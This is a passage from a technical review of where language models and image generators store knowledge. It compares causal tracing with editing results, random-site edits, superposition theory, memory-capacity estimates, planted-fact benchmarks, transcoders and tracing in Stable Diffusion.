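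Hase and colleagues still found very little relationship between tracing and editing success on harder tests, which leave more room for one. For paraphrases, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. For the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbour scores, layer explained 62.0% and tracing added 0.9 points. The conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL, on the zsRE questions, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. It even held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a link should have been easiest to find.

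A noisy tracing score could also produce a weak correlation. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three differently worded prompts, and the peak moved from layer 16 to layer 12 to layer 20. Three prompts are too few to generalise from, but if the peak usually moves this much, tracing a single prompt is a poor guide to where the fact is. In that case the weak correlation wouldn't show that facts have no location, but this wouldn't help someone who has to choose a layer to edit.

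The best place to edit also depends on what the editor wants to preserve. After each edit, Hase and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text that the original model had written about the subject. Later layers were generally better places to edit by this measure, but earlier layers did better on the other scores.

### Edits that resemble tracing

Tracing and ROME differ in several ways that might hide a link between their results. Tracing uses a noisy subject and tries to recover the true answer, while ROME uses a clean subject and writes a false answer. Hase and colleagues therefore tested four variants of the editing task. The table shows how much variance in rewrite scores the choice of layer explained, and how many percentage points tracing added, for ROME and for fine-tuning five adjacent layers.

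| Task | Aim of the edit | ROME: layer | ROME: added by tracing | Fine-tuning: layer | Fine-tuning: added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Produce a false answer | 94.7% | 0.1 | 77.5% | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy | 29.4% | 1.5 | 75.1% | 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 85.7% | 0.0 | 69.8% | 0.2 |
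| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 88.0% | 0.0 | 42.4% | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Produce the true answer from a noisy subject | 42.2% | 0.3 | 63.4% | 3.2 |

A small link between tracing results and edit success reappears in Fact Forcing, but only with fine-tuning. Fact Forcing is the task most like causal tracing, because in both the model must reach the right answer despite a noisy subject. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noise, since changing the target or the direction of the edit made little difference in the other tasks. Tracing therefore seems to give some information about where to edit a model so that it can handle a noisy input, though nobody needs to do this in practice.

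Fact Erasure is more relevant to storage. If a layer holds a fact, damaging that layer should be an especially good way to remove it, yet tracing added at most 0.3 points with any of the four editing methods. However, Fact Erasure doesn't quite test where the old fact had been, because each method searches for any weight change that makes "Spain" less likely, and that change may suppress the word while leaving its original source intact.

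### Random places work too

A successful edit at a chosen place is weak evidence that the behaviour is localised there if the same procedure also succeeds at random places. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

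Wang and Veitch began by repeating an earlier method that trains a linear readout on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate readouts. It then adds to each selected head's output a fixed vector that points from the head's average activation on false answers towards its average on true ones. This made the model's answers more truthful, and the selected heads did clearly better than 16 different sets of 16 random heads edited the same way. By the usual standards this would be good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

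But the fixed vector depends on the same activations as the readout. A head with a poor readout gets a poor vector, so its failure may reflect a badly chosen edit. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the selected heads improved the combined score for truthful and informative answers about as much as unrestricted fine-tuning did. The same random sets that had failed with the fixed vector often did just as well.

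They also optimised edits at 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of these edits were as effective as the unrestricted fine-tuning, though none of the five heads had a particularly accurate readout. So even when editing a single head has the largest effect anyone could expect, that does not show that the behaviour is located there.

The edit adds its vector through one head's output weights, but it sets the strength of that vector from the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so it can use information that the chosen head lacks. This makes the success of random heads less surprising, but it also weakens any claim that such an edit isolates a head.

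The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still be specially connected in some way to how the model scores answers. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency, which might be easier to induce from many places than a particular fact. But Pan and colleagues also succeeded in editing facts through random neurons, and these edits did worse than edits to the located neurons mainly when a prompt used another name for the subject. Comparisons with random sites should therefore test reworded prompts as well as the edited one.

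### How an edit can create its own route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way a layer can appear to hold information it doesn't normally contribute. It studies patches that copy the part of an activation lying along one direction and leave the rest unchanged.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first has an activation of 1 on a prompt about Paris and −1 on a prompt about Rome, but its output weights are zero, so it can't affect the answer. The second has an activation of 0 on both prompts, but raising it would push the answer towards Paris. On these prompts, the layer therefore contributes nothing to the model's choice between Paris and Rome.

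Now patch from Paris into Rome along the direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations have components of 1/√2 and −1/√2 along *v*, a difference of √2, so the patched activation is

$$(-1,0)+\sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second neuron is now active, and the model answers "Paris". The patch used information about the city from the first neuron, which has no effect on the answer, to activate the second, which affects the answer but carries no information about the city. Anyone who saw only the answer would conclude that *v* represents the city.

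Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway. They found such directions in a real language model, in a feed-forward layer that contributes almost nothing when the model chooses between two names. They also found them in factual recall, and showed that a patch along one direction is nearly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit. ROME could therefore succeed in a layer that never held the fact, by connecting a pattern that identifies the subject to an output that the layer does not normally produce for it. They offer this as an explanation for Hase and colleagues' results, though it does not show that every successful ROME edit works this way.

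### Tracing the relation instead of the subject

The located site also depends on which part of the prompt the experimenter corrupts. Meng and colleagues mostly corrupted the subject. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, corrupted the words for the relation in 1,207 factual statements, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The important sites moved to higher feed-forward layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers. Someone who always edited at the located site would therefore edit different places for the same fact, depending on which words were corrupted.

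Wei and colleagues also compared edits aimed at the relation with edits aimed at the entity, assuming that changing either should change the fact. The table shows the percentage of ROME edits that succeeded on each kind of test.

| Model | What the edit targeted | Success on entity test | Success on relation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Relation | 27.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Entity | 99.9 | 96.1 |
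| GPT-J | Relation | 31.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J | Entity | 100.0 | 91.4 |

They conclude that models store entities and relations separately. The results only partly support this. Separate storage should prevent edits from carrying over in either direction, but entity edits carried over well. The failures could instead arise because a ROME edit tied to the words for a relation may do nothing when a test prompt produces a different key, however the model stores the fact. The moving trace is more informative about localisation.

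Li, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, report that editing relations works better in layer 5 than in layer 17. But the success rates on paraphrases were 41.1% and 40.7%, compared with 39.3% for the unedited model, so editing either layer helped little and the difference between them is negligible.

### Evidence from newer models

Later studies have mostly compared average tracing results with average edit scores, which leaves Hase and colleagues' result for individual facts unchallenged. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo edited 500 facts at different tokens and layers. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, as tracing suggested, and much less well at later tokens. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers, and the best range overlapped with the range found by tracing but was not identical to it.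 They therefore chose their layers by trying edits directly.

Park and Jo also found that editing at the right location doesn't guarantee success. Edits with one-token answers worked about as well in the diffusion models as in ordinary ones, but edits with longer answers failed much more often. Diffusion models fill in a long answer over several steps, and the edit had been optimised only for when the whole answer was blank. Optimising it for partly filled answers as well recovered much of the lost performance at the same location.

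*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to tracing. In models that take spoken input, edits were better and more specific at the layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. The best edits used the first word of the subject for speech and the last word for text, matching the tracing results in both cases. This supports using tracing to choose a general region to edit. However, the comparison covers only a few configurations and doesn't show that tracing an individual fact would improve the edit to that fact.

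Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, reverse the usual order and use edits to locate knowledge. They used MEMIT to edit layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. In their reproduction of causal tracing, this band had the largest gap between the effects of cutting the feed-forward path and the attention path. They also tried MEMIT in eight bands on the same 1,000 CounterFact facts. A comparison like this can identify a good band for the average fact, but it can't show whether each fact's own trace predicts its best band.

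To see what an edit changes, Friedman and Song used a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers from a large dictionary of features. It yields an attribution graph, which shows how active features contribute to each other and to the answer. They made one graph before the edit and one after, and looked for features that had disappeared or appeared.

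After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, most of the features that disappeared were at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 25, including one that responds to text about the Louvre in Paris. Many of the new features were at the end of the tower's name in layers 7 to 10, inside the band where MEMIT writes. Some of these seem to reflect the act of editing. One feature in layer 7, which has no clear meaning, was among the top-ranked features in 12 of 25 edits on unrelated subjects, so edits to different facts can produce the same change in the same place.

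Comparing the original graph with the edited one requires heavy filtering. Without it, across 500 edits, 94.4% of the entries in the edited graph counted as new and 27.2% of the entries in the original graph counted as lost. Counting only changes larger than those the edit caused on neighbouring facts cut these figures to 14.0% and 3.2%.

Friedman and Song then tested groups of features in the unedited model, on 24 facts. They compared the top 5% from their method with the same number of features ranked only by influence on the answer. Without the filter, activating their features raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the influence ranking. The two methods were about equally good at suppressing the old answer without the filter (42.4 and 41.3), but the influence ranking was better with it (35.3 against 24.8).

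The old answer matters more for the question of storage, because the model learned it in training. The influence ranking for the old answer comes from the original graph, so the edit added little or nothing to the search for features that support the old fact. Friedman and Song acknowledge Hase and colleagues' finding. They also acknowledge that the transcoder they used, which other researchers had built for the unedited model and which they left unchanged, describes the model less well on edited prompts.

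### What defenders of tracing can say

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing measures where the model's activations carry information about a fact, while editing depends on where changing the weights can alter the answer. They still credit tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. This is a reasonable defence of tracing as a measurement, but it means that a trace can't be used to infer the best layer to edit, and that a successful edit can't confirm the trace.

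Defenders of Meng and colleagues can also say that the hypothesis never implied one best layer for each fact. If any middle layer can store any fact, edits should succeed throughout the middle of the model, whichever layer training happened to use. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar when they write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." ROME's broad success fits this hypothesis but extends further than it predicts, with rewrite scores above 96% even at layers 1 and 25, well outside the middle. Hase and colleagues also doubt that layers are as interchangeable as Meng and colleagues suggest, because swapping layers arbitrarily greatly damages a transformer's performance.

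The residual stream offers a simpler explanation for why edits work in so many places, since one large addition to it can outweigh what other layers supply. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 3 to the score of "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 adds 8 to the score of "Paris". If the two words otherwise have equal scores, the probability of "Paris" is

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+e^3}\approx 0.99$$

The later layers still add their 3 for "Seattle", so the edit overrides the old fact without changing it. An edit after layer 20 could do the same.

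An override works only if it happens before the model uses the information. *MicroLens* (2026) tested questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing the representation of "Texas" at the word "Dallas" redirected the answer 92% to 98% of the time from layer 7. Once the information had passed to the end of the prompt, "Texas" was just as readable there, but replacing it almost never changed the answer. The range of layers where an edit works may show when the model still needs the subject's information rather than where it stores the fact.

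### The same test for image generators

Hase and colleagues include the work on image units and on rewriting image generators among the many studies that check a location by intervening there. They object that such checks show only that an intervention works, not whether it works better where the localisation score is higher or whether it would work as well elsewhere. In 2023 they knew of no work mainly about how localisation relates to editing.

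An equivalent image test would give each group of units in a generator a score for trees, then edit the weights of high-scoring and low-scoring groups under the same limit on the size of the change. It would then check whether the score predicts which edits remove trees without damaging the buildings. The image results described earlier do not include this comparison, so they do not show whether tree units are the best place to edit. The nearest evidence is the watermark experiment, where editing along one direction worked better than zeroing the best-matching units, so at least in that case the located units were not the best target.

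The random-unit control in *GAN Dissection* does not fill the gap either. Zeroing random units left the glitches in place, but zero is a fixed value, and edits to random attention heads also failed when they used fixed vectors. A closer parallel to Wang and Veitch would be to optimise the values of 20 random units to make the trees disappear. If that worked, successful edits would be poor evidence for the location of trees too. The ablation results would still be evidence, because the experimenter cannot write in a new effect by setting a unit to zero.

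## Why single neurons might or might not carry facts: theory and planted-fact experiments

Edits succeed at so many sites that they reveal little about where a fact was stored during training. Another approach is to work out theoretically when a network should represent something with a dedicated neuron. Researchers have also planted information in weights they chose, so they can test localisation methods against a known answer.

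### Why a neuron's axis might be special

The nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron of a feed-forward layer separately, which favours aligning concepts with neurons. Suppose two neurons represent two features, A and B, and σ turns negative numbers into zero. If each feature has its own neuron, an input containing only B gives the activations (0, 1), which σ leaves unchanged. But if A lies along (1, 1)/√2 and B along (1, −1)/√2, the same input gives (0.71, −0.71), which σ turns into (0.71, 0). Reading this along the two directions gives 0.5 for each feature, so B is halved and A appears to be half present, although the input didn't contain it.

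In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call axes of this kind a privileged basis. They stress that such a basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. This account fits the rotation test on image classifiers, in which units matched far more concepts than random directions did.

The incentive can't explain why facts in language models might be localised differently from trees in image generators. Convolutional layers and transformer feed-forward layers both apply σ to each coordinate separately, so both have special axes. If neurons have less distinct meanings in language models, something else must be keeping features from aligning with those axes.

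### More features than neurons

Superposition is the leading candidate explanation for why single neurons might not carry facts. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give every feature its own direction even when features outnumber neurons. The drawback is interference, because an active feature makes others look slightly active too.

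To find out when this is worthwhile, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column *i* of *W* is the direction that stands for feature *i*. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

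$$L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

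An example simple enough to work out by hand has three features in two dimensions, with *b* set to zero. The features' directions have length 1 and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, so any two have a dot product of −½.

| Features present | Before the ReLU | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

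The network recovers a single feature perfectly because the ReLU removes the negative interference. Two features come back at half strength, and three cancel out completely. The alternative is to store only A and B, at right angles, and always guess the average value of C. If each feature is independently present with probability *p*, and has the value 1 when present, the expected squared errors are

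$$E_{\text{triangle}} = \tfrac{3}{2}p^2(1-p) + 3p^3, \qquad E_{\text{drop C}} = p(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.5, the triangle has an error of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for dropping C. At *p* = 0.05, the triangle's error is 0.004, about a twelfth of the 0.048 for dropping C. Superposition gives a lower error when features are rare because they seldom occur together.

This network has no nonlinearity on *h*, so the triangle's orientation relative to the two axes is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When they were present 20% to 50% of the time, three neurons still had one feature each and the other two shared three. At 5% to 8%, every neuron was polysemantic, meaning it served several features. At 4% or below,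 each feature had its own pair of neurons. This used all ten possible pairs, so each neuron served four features.

Most facts are rare in this sense. For example, only a tiny fraction of tokens in ordinary text concern the Space Needle. Results from the toy networks suggest that such facts should share neurons, while very common concepts may not need to. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also found, in toy models, that more frequent features tend to be better represented. This would fit the entity cells for famous people.

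Elhage and colleagues also found that features which never occur together tend to share dimensions when a network has fewer dimensions than features. Two unrelated people are seldom the subject at the same token, so a network could represent both with the same neurons with little interference. A neuron that responds reliably to one person might then also respond to the other.

These networks are much simpler than a language model. The ten-feature results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each sparsity, and the task does not require the hidden ReLU. Superposition still appeared in a task that did require it, computing absolute values, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results generalise to real networks.

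### Counting units, objects and facts

A middle layer of the image generators has 512 units, and the segmentation network in *GAN Dissection* distinguishes at most 336 object classes. Even if one generator drew every class, the layer would have about 1.5 units for each. Gemma-2-2B has 26 feed-forward layers with 9,216 neurons each, or 239,616 in all, which is typical of the smaller models that Li and Subramani studied. English Wikipedia has several million articles, each containing many facts. A model of this size has too few neurons for every article to have its own, let alone every fact.

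The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't a proof. 336 is only the number of things the segmentation network can label, and a generator must also represent materials, lighting and positions. Human raters could find no consistent word for most units in one layer, so spare capacity alone can't explain why other units have clear meanings. A language model also doesn't have to store everything in Wikipedia. It could have separate neurons for some famous subjects and pack the others together, as the toy networks did with important and unimportant features.

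A model might also need fewer separate entries than there are facts. If the model answers "Italy" because the Colosseum and the word "country" each raise that answer's score, some of the components involved can help answer many other questions.

How rarely a feature appears may matter more than the number of features per neuron. Trees appear in pictures far more often than most individual people appear in text. Under the toy theory, trees would therefore be more likely to get dedicated units, and people to share neurons, even if both networks had the same number of features per neuron.

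### How many facts fit

A layer that works as an associative memory can hold many more facts than it has neurons if retrieval only has to be good enough to pick the right word. Suppose it stores *N* facts with keys that aren't exactly perpendicular:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T, \qquad W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

The last term is interference from the other facts. If the keys are random vectors of length 1 over *d* neurons, and the values are random vectors of length 1 with *m* coordinates, the right word scores about 1. A wrong word's score is noise around zero, with a standard deviation of about

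$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{d\,m}}$$

The number of facts can therefore grow roughly in proportion to *dm*, the number of weights in the matrix, rather than *d*, the number of neurons. A layer the size of GPT-2 Small's has 3,072 neurons and outputs 768 numbers. If it stored 50,000 facts that all had different answers, the noise would be about 0.15. The highest wrong score would typically be about 0.6, so the right word would still nearly always score highest.

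That is 16 facts per neuron, but no fact is stored in a single neuron. Zeroing one neuron would lower a correct answer's score by only about 1/3,072. In a real layer, keys are correlated and many facts share an answer, so it would hold fewer facts at the same accuracy. The calculation shows that a layer can store facts this way, but it doesn't show that training makes it do so.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information trained models store. They invented up to 20 million people and wrote a short biography for each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. Because they drew the details at random, they could calculate how much information each person adds. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, or log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits, and a university is one of 300, or about 8 bits. Each person's details total about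 48 bits, plus a few more for the name.

GPT-2-style models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model the size of GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, could store the training facts about nearly 5 million people. It has 36,864 neurons, so that would be more than 120 people per neuron, and a model that stores facts this densely can't keep each person in a separate neuron.

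Real models also use their capacity for other things. When seven out of eight training tokens came from useless "junk" biographies, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. The same reduction would still leave roughly three people per neuron in the example above.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a similar, later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters. If that is right, Gemma-2-2B must leave out most of those facts.

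None of these figures shows where a given fact is stored. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even models with no feed-forward layers came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can evidently store facts too. The head weights that link a subject directly to its answer also suggested this. In a model with both kinds of layer, the total doesn't show how much each kind stores.

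### Sparse readouts in real models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in real language models. They trained readouts to detect a feature of the text from at most *k* neurons in a layer. The smallest *k* that works is the number of neurons the readout needs. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

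In early layers, the models represented phrases such as "social security" by combining several polysemantic neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a broad property of the text, such as being Python code. The weights suggested that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers use much more superposition than the rest.

Larger models generally used fewer neurons per feature, but this varied by feature. As models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, some split into finer features, and others hardly changed.

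Gurnee and colleagues explain that the choice of examples can make a readout misleading. If the examples are politicians' names and random words, a neuron that detects people in general will seem to detect politicians. If the examples are the names of politicians and of other people, a neuron that detects anything political will seem to detect politicians too. They therefore say that researchers cannot yet make conclusive claims about neurons with a single meaning.

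A full name is a rare, specific combination of tokens, so it is more like "social security" than like Python code. Yet most of the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B were in layers 0 to 5, which are mostly within the part of the network where Gurnee and colleagues suspect the most superposition. Both can be true if an entity cell that responds reliably to Obama also responds to unrelated phrases, which the search for entity cells did not rule out.

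### Finding information that researchers planted

Nobody knows in advance where a model stores a fact it learned in ordinary training. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, therefore planted information in neurons they chose themselves. Their INJ benchmark uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of a model's neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether five localisation methods could find those neurons.

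All five methods did far better than chance. The best, Hard Concrete, gives each neuron an adjustable strength, much as *GAN Dissection* did for units. It then uses gradient descent to turn off as many neurons as possible while keeping the model able to produce the sequence. When Chang and colleagues planted a sentence in 0.1% of the neurons and had the method select 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of four models.

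This is good evidence that the method can detect a planted location, though not precisely. It selected five times as many neurons as held the sentence, so at least four out of five of the neurons it selected were wrong. The planting also forces each sentence into a small set of neurons, which ordinary training may never do. In GPT-2 XL, 0.1% is about 300 neurons, so even the smaller sets were much larger than a single neuron. The researchers picked these sets at random, so the result is also consistent with the successful edits to random neurons.

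The DEL benchmark instead uses sequences that models memorised during their original training, such as addresses and famous quotations. Chang and colleagues zeroed the neurons each method identified, then measured how many of the sequence's tokens the model still predicted correctly. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after zeroing 0.5% of the neurons, or about 1,500 in GPT-2 XL.

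| Model and method | Target sequence | Other memorised sequences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, random neurons | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B, integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B, random neurons | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The neurons matter much more to the target than to other sequences. Integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, damaged other sequences less but also erased less of the target. None of the methods erased a sequence cleanly.

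Zeroing the neurons identified for one address often damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and zeroing those for a poem could damage its recall of lines from Shakespeare or the Bible. Either the method failed to find the neurons specific to each sequence, or the model uses shared neurons for related sequences. Chang and colleagues could not tell which, because they had not planted these sequences in known neurons.

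They also compared zeroing a few neurons in each of 47 layers with zeroing the same total number in one layer. Spreading the ablation erased more of the target sequence than concentrating it in any layer except the first, and ablating only the first layer also badly damaged other sequences. This suggests that the memory of a sequence is distributed over many layers. However, a model can recite a passage word for word without knowing the facts in it, since knowing a fact includes being able to recall it when the wording changes.

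*LACUNA* (2026) extends the planting approach to personal data. It divides invented personal profiles into six groups and trains a model further so that each group changes only its own separate set of weights. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method, meant to make the model forget one group, changes the weights that hold that group. Without this check, a method might pass a test by suppressing an answer elsewhere in the model, just as an edit can override a fact without replacing it.

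### Training knowledge into chosen weights

With other methods, developers choose in advance which parameters should store certain knowledge, so that they can remove it later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) divides a model's parameters into a set to keep and a set to delete. Training on text with the unwanted knowledge updates only the deletable set. Developers switch that set off for some of the other text, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. After training, they set the deletable parameters to zero.

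Forcing knowledge into particular neurons can harm a model's performance. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tested a similar approach that divides each feed-forward layer into neurons for memorised sequences and neurons for general knowledge. The model did worse than an ordinary one even with its memorisation neurons in place, and removing them made it worse still. The paper concludes that a network needs some neurons that learn from all the text. The method was close to an earlier one that *Beyond Data Filtering* criticises as more disruptive, so these drawbacks may not apply to every version.

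Moving knowledge that a model already has is harder still. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds removable experts to a pretrained mixture-of-experts model and tries to shift hazardous knowledge into them. It measures the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge where guessing scores about 25%. When the only intervention in training was to stop hazardous text from updating the original experts, the model still scored 68.4% after the new experts were removed, because the original ones kept what they had already learned.

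The full method adds two mechanisms, one that pushes the original experts to forget and one that sends hazardous text to the new experts. With only one mechanism, the score after removal was still 65.9% or 70.2%, depending on which one, and using both left the least knowledge.

These experiments show that training can concentrate knowledge in a chosen part of a network. They are weak evidence that ordinary training does so, because ordinary training applies no pressure to put knowledge in a particular place. The chosen parts are also large groups of parameters, and a group can be removed cleanly even if each of its neurons serves many facts.

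### Whether a different unit would help

If superposition is the problem, the solution may be to stop looking at neurons and look for the feature directions instead. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a large dictionary of directions and rewriting each activation vector *a* as a combination of a few of them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b), \qquad a \approx W_{dec}\,f$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits how many entries of *f* are active. In the triangle example, a dictionary with three entries could recover A, B and C separately, although the layer has only two dimensions. A fact that seems spread over hundreds of neurons might likewise depend on only a few dictionary entries.

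But a dictionary can score well without having found the model's own features. Baselines with random components performed about as well as trained sparse autoencoders on several benchmarks of interpretability, sparse readouts and causal editing. In synthetic data with known features, autoencoders can reconstruct activations well but recover the features poorly. So a fact that looks localised in one dictionary might look almost as localised in another that has learned little about the model.

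Transcoders, like the one Friedman and Song used, learn a similar dictionary to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are single neurons. They counted a feature as a neuron if both the direction that activates it and the direction it writes closely matched those of one neuron. Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, such features were common in late layers and rare in early ones. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, they made up 5.9% of the dictionary but accounted for 57.9% of feature activations. In those of the largest, they made up 37.1% of the dictionary and accounted for 82.8% of activations.

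These features were also the most reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights. When each transcoder had about 32,000 entries, 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. With a million entries each, only 22,000 features appeared in both. That is about the number of neurons in the layer, which has 20,480 if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

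This is the strongest recent argument for treating neurons as meaningful units, and it is consistent with Arora and colleagues' compact neuron circuits. But it applies mainly to late layers and to a neuron's strongest activations. Over their full range of activations, individual neurons responded to more varied things than transcoder features did.

The result most relevant to facts concerns 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons in the ordinary models, the figure was close to zero. Yet readouts from the same neurons averaged 0.988 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A neuron can therefore appear to detect a phrase very well in a probing test even though something else activates it most strongly.

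Two-word phrases, like the names of people and places, are numerous and individually rare, so the toy theory predicts that neurons will share them. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons rose to 20.1%. This fits the idea that a shortage of neurons is part of the problem, although the models also differ in other ways.

Although the transcoder succeeded with phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far its phrase features correspond to anything in the original model. Features that don't match neurons vary more between training runs, and in some transcoders many remain close to their random starting directions.

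A reliable dictionary entry for the Space Needle would be a direction that combines several neurons, perhaps hundreds, much like the direction along which a rank-one edit changes a layer. Even finding such an entry would therefore not support the claim that single neurons carry facts.

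## Models that mix the two cases: diffusion models, vision transformers and multimodal models

The experiments on image generators and on language models differ in data, architecture, training objective and the kind of knowledge tested. Any of these differences could explain why turning off 20 units often removes most of an object, while turning off a small set of neurons seldom removes a fact. Some newer models share features with both kinds of model, so researchers can compare models that differ in only some of these ways.

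### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

A text-to-image diffusion model learns by predicting the noise that researchers have added to captioned pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, a transformer text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and a UNet, which mixes convolutional and attention layers, removes the noise. The prompt reaches the UNet through cross-attention layers, where each position in the picture draws on the prompt's vectors.

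In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to this model. (Basu's group is separate from David Bau's.) They added noise to the word vector for a subject such as "Van Gogh", then restored one layer's clean output at every denoising step. They used CLIP-Score, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches a caption, to judge whether the subject had returned.

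In the UNet, many layers could each restore an attribute on their own, and which layers could do so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer could restore an artist's style but not an object, a colour or an action. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject's name, could restore any of the four kinds of attribute, and it worked for all of them. GPT-2 XL's early site was also at the last token of the name, perhaps because both networks process text from left to right, but it was in the middle feed-forward layers.

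The encoder's single site might only identify Van Gogh as the painter, with the UNet supplying the brushwork. The site would then hold something like an entity cell's label, and the knowledge of what his paintings look like would be in the UNet, where tracing found no single site.

Basu and colleagues then edited the output matrix of the encoder's first self-attention layer. For each caption they took the layer's key *k*, and as the new value *v* they used the output that the layer already gives for a replacement caption. They chose the matrix *W* that minimises

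$$\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W - W'\rVert^2$$

where *W′* is the old matrix. The solution is the MEMIT formula with *C₀* = λ*I*, so it protects all directions equally instead of favouring the ones that common keys use. After an edit to the president of the United States, the CLIP-Score for the outdated answer, Donald Trump, fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

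The same edit failed at the encoder's 11 other self-attention layers. Tracing therefore predicted where to edit, which it failed to do in Hase and colleagues' tests of ROME. The type of edit may explain the difference, because this method uses a fixed target and ROME uses a trained one. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, edits at random places failed with a fixed vector but often worked with a trained one.

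### Two methods, two answers

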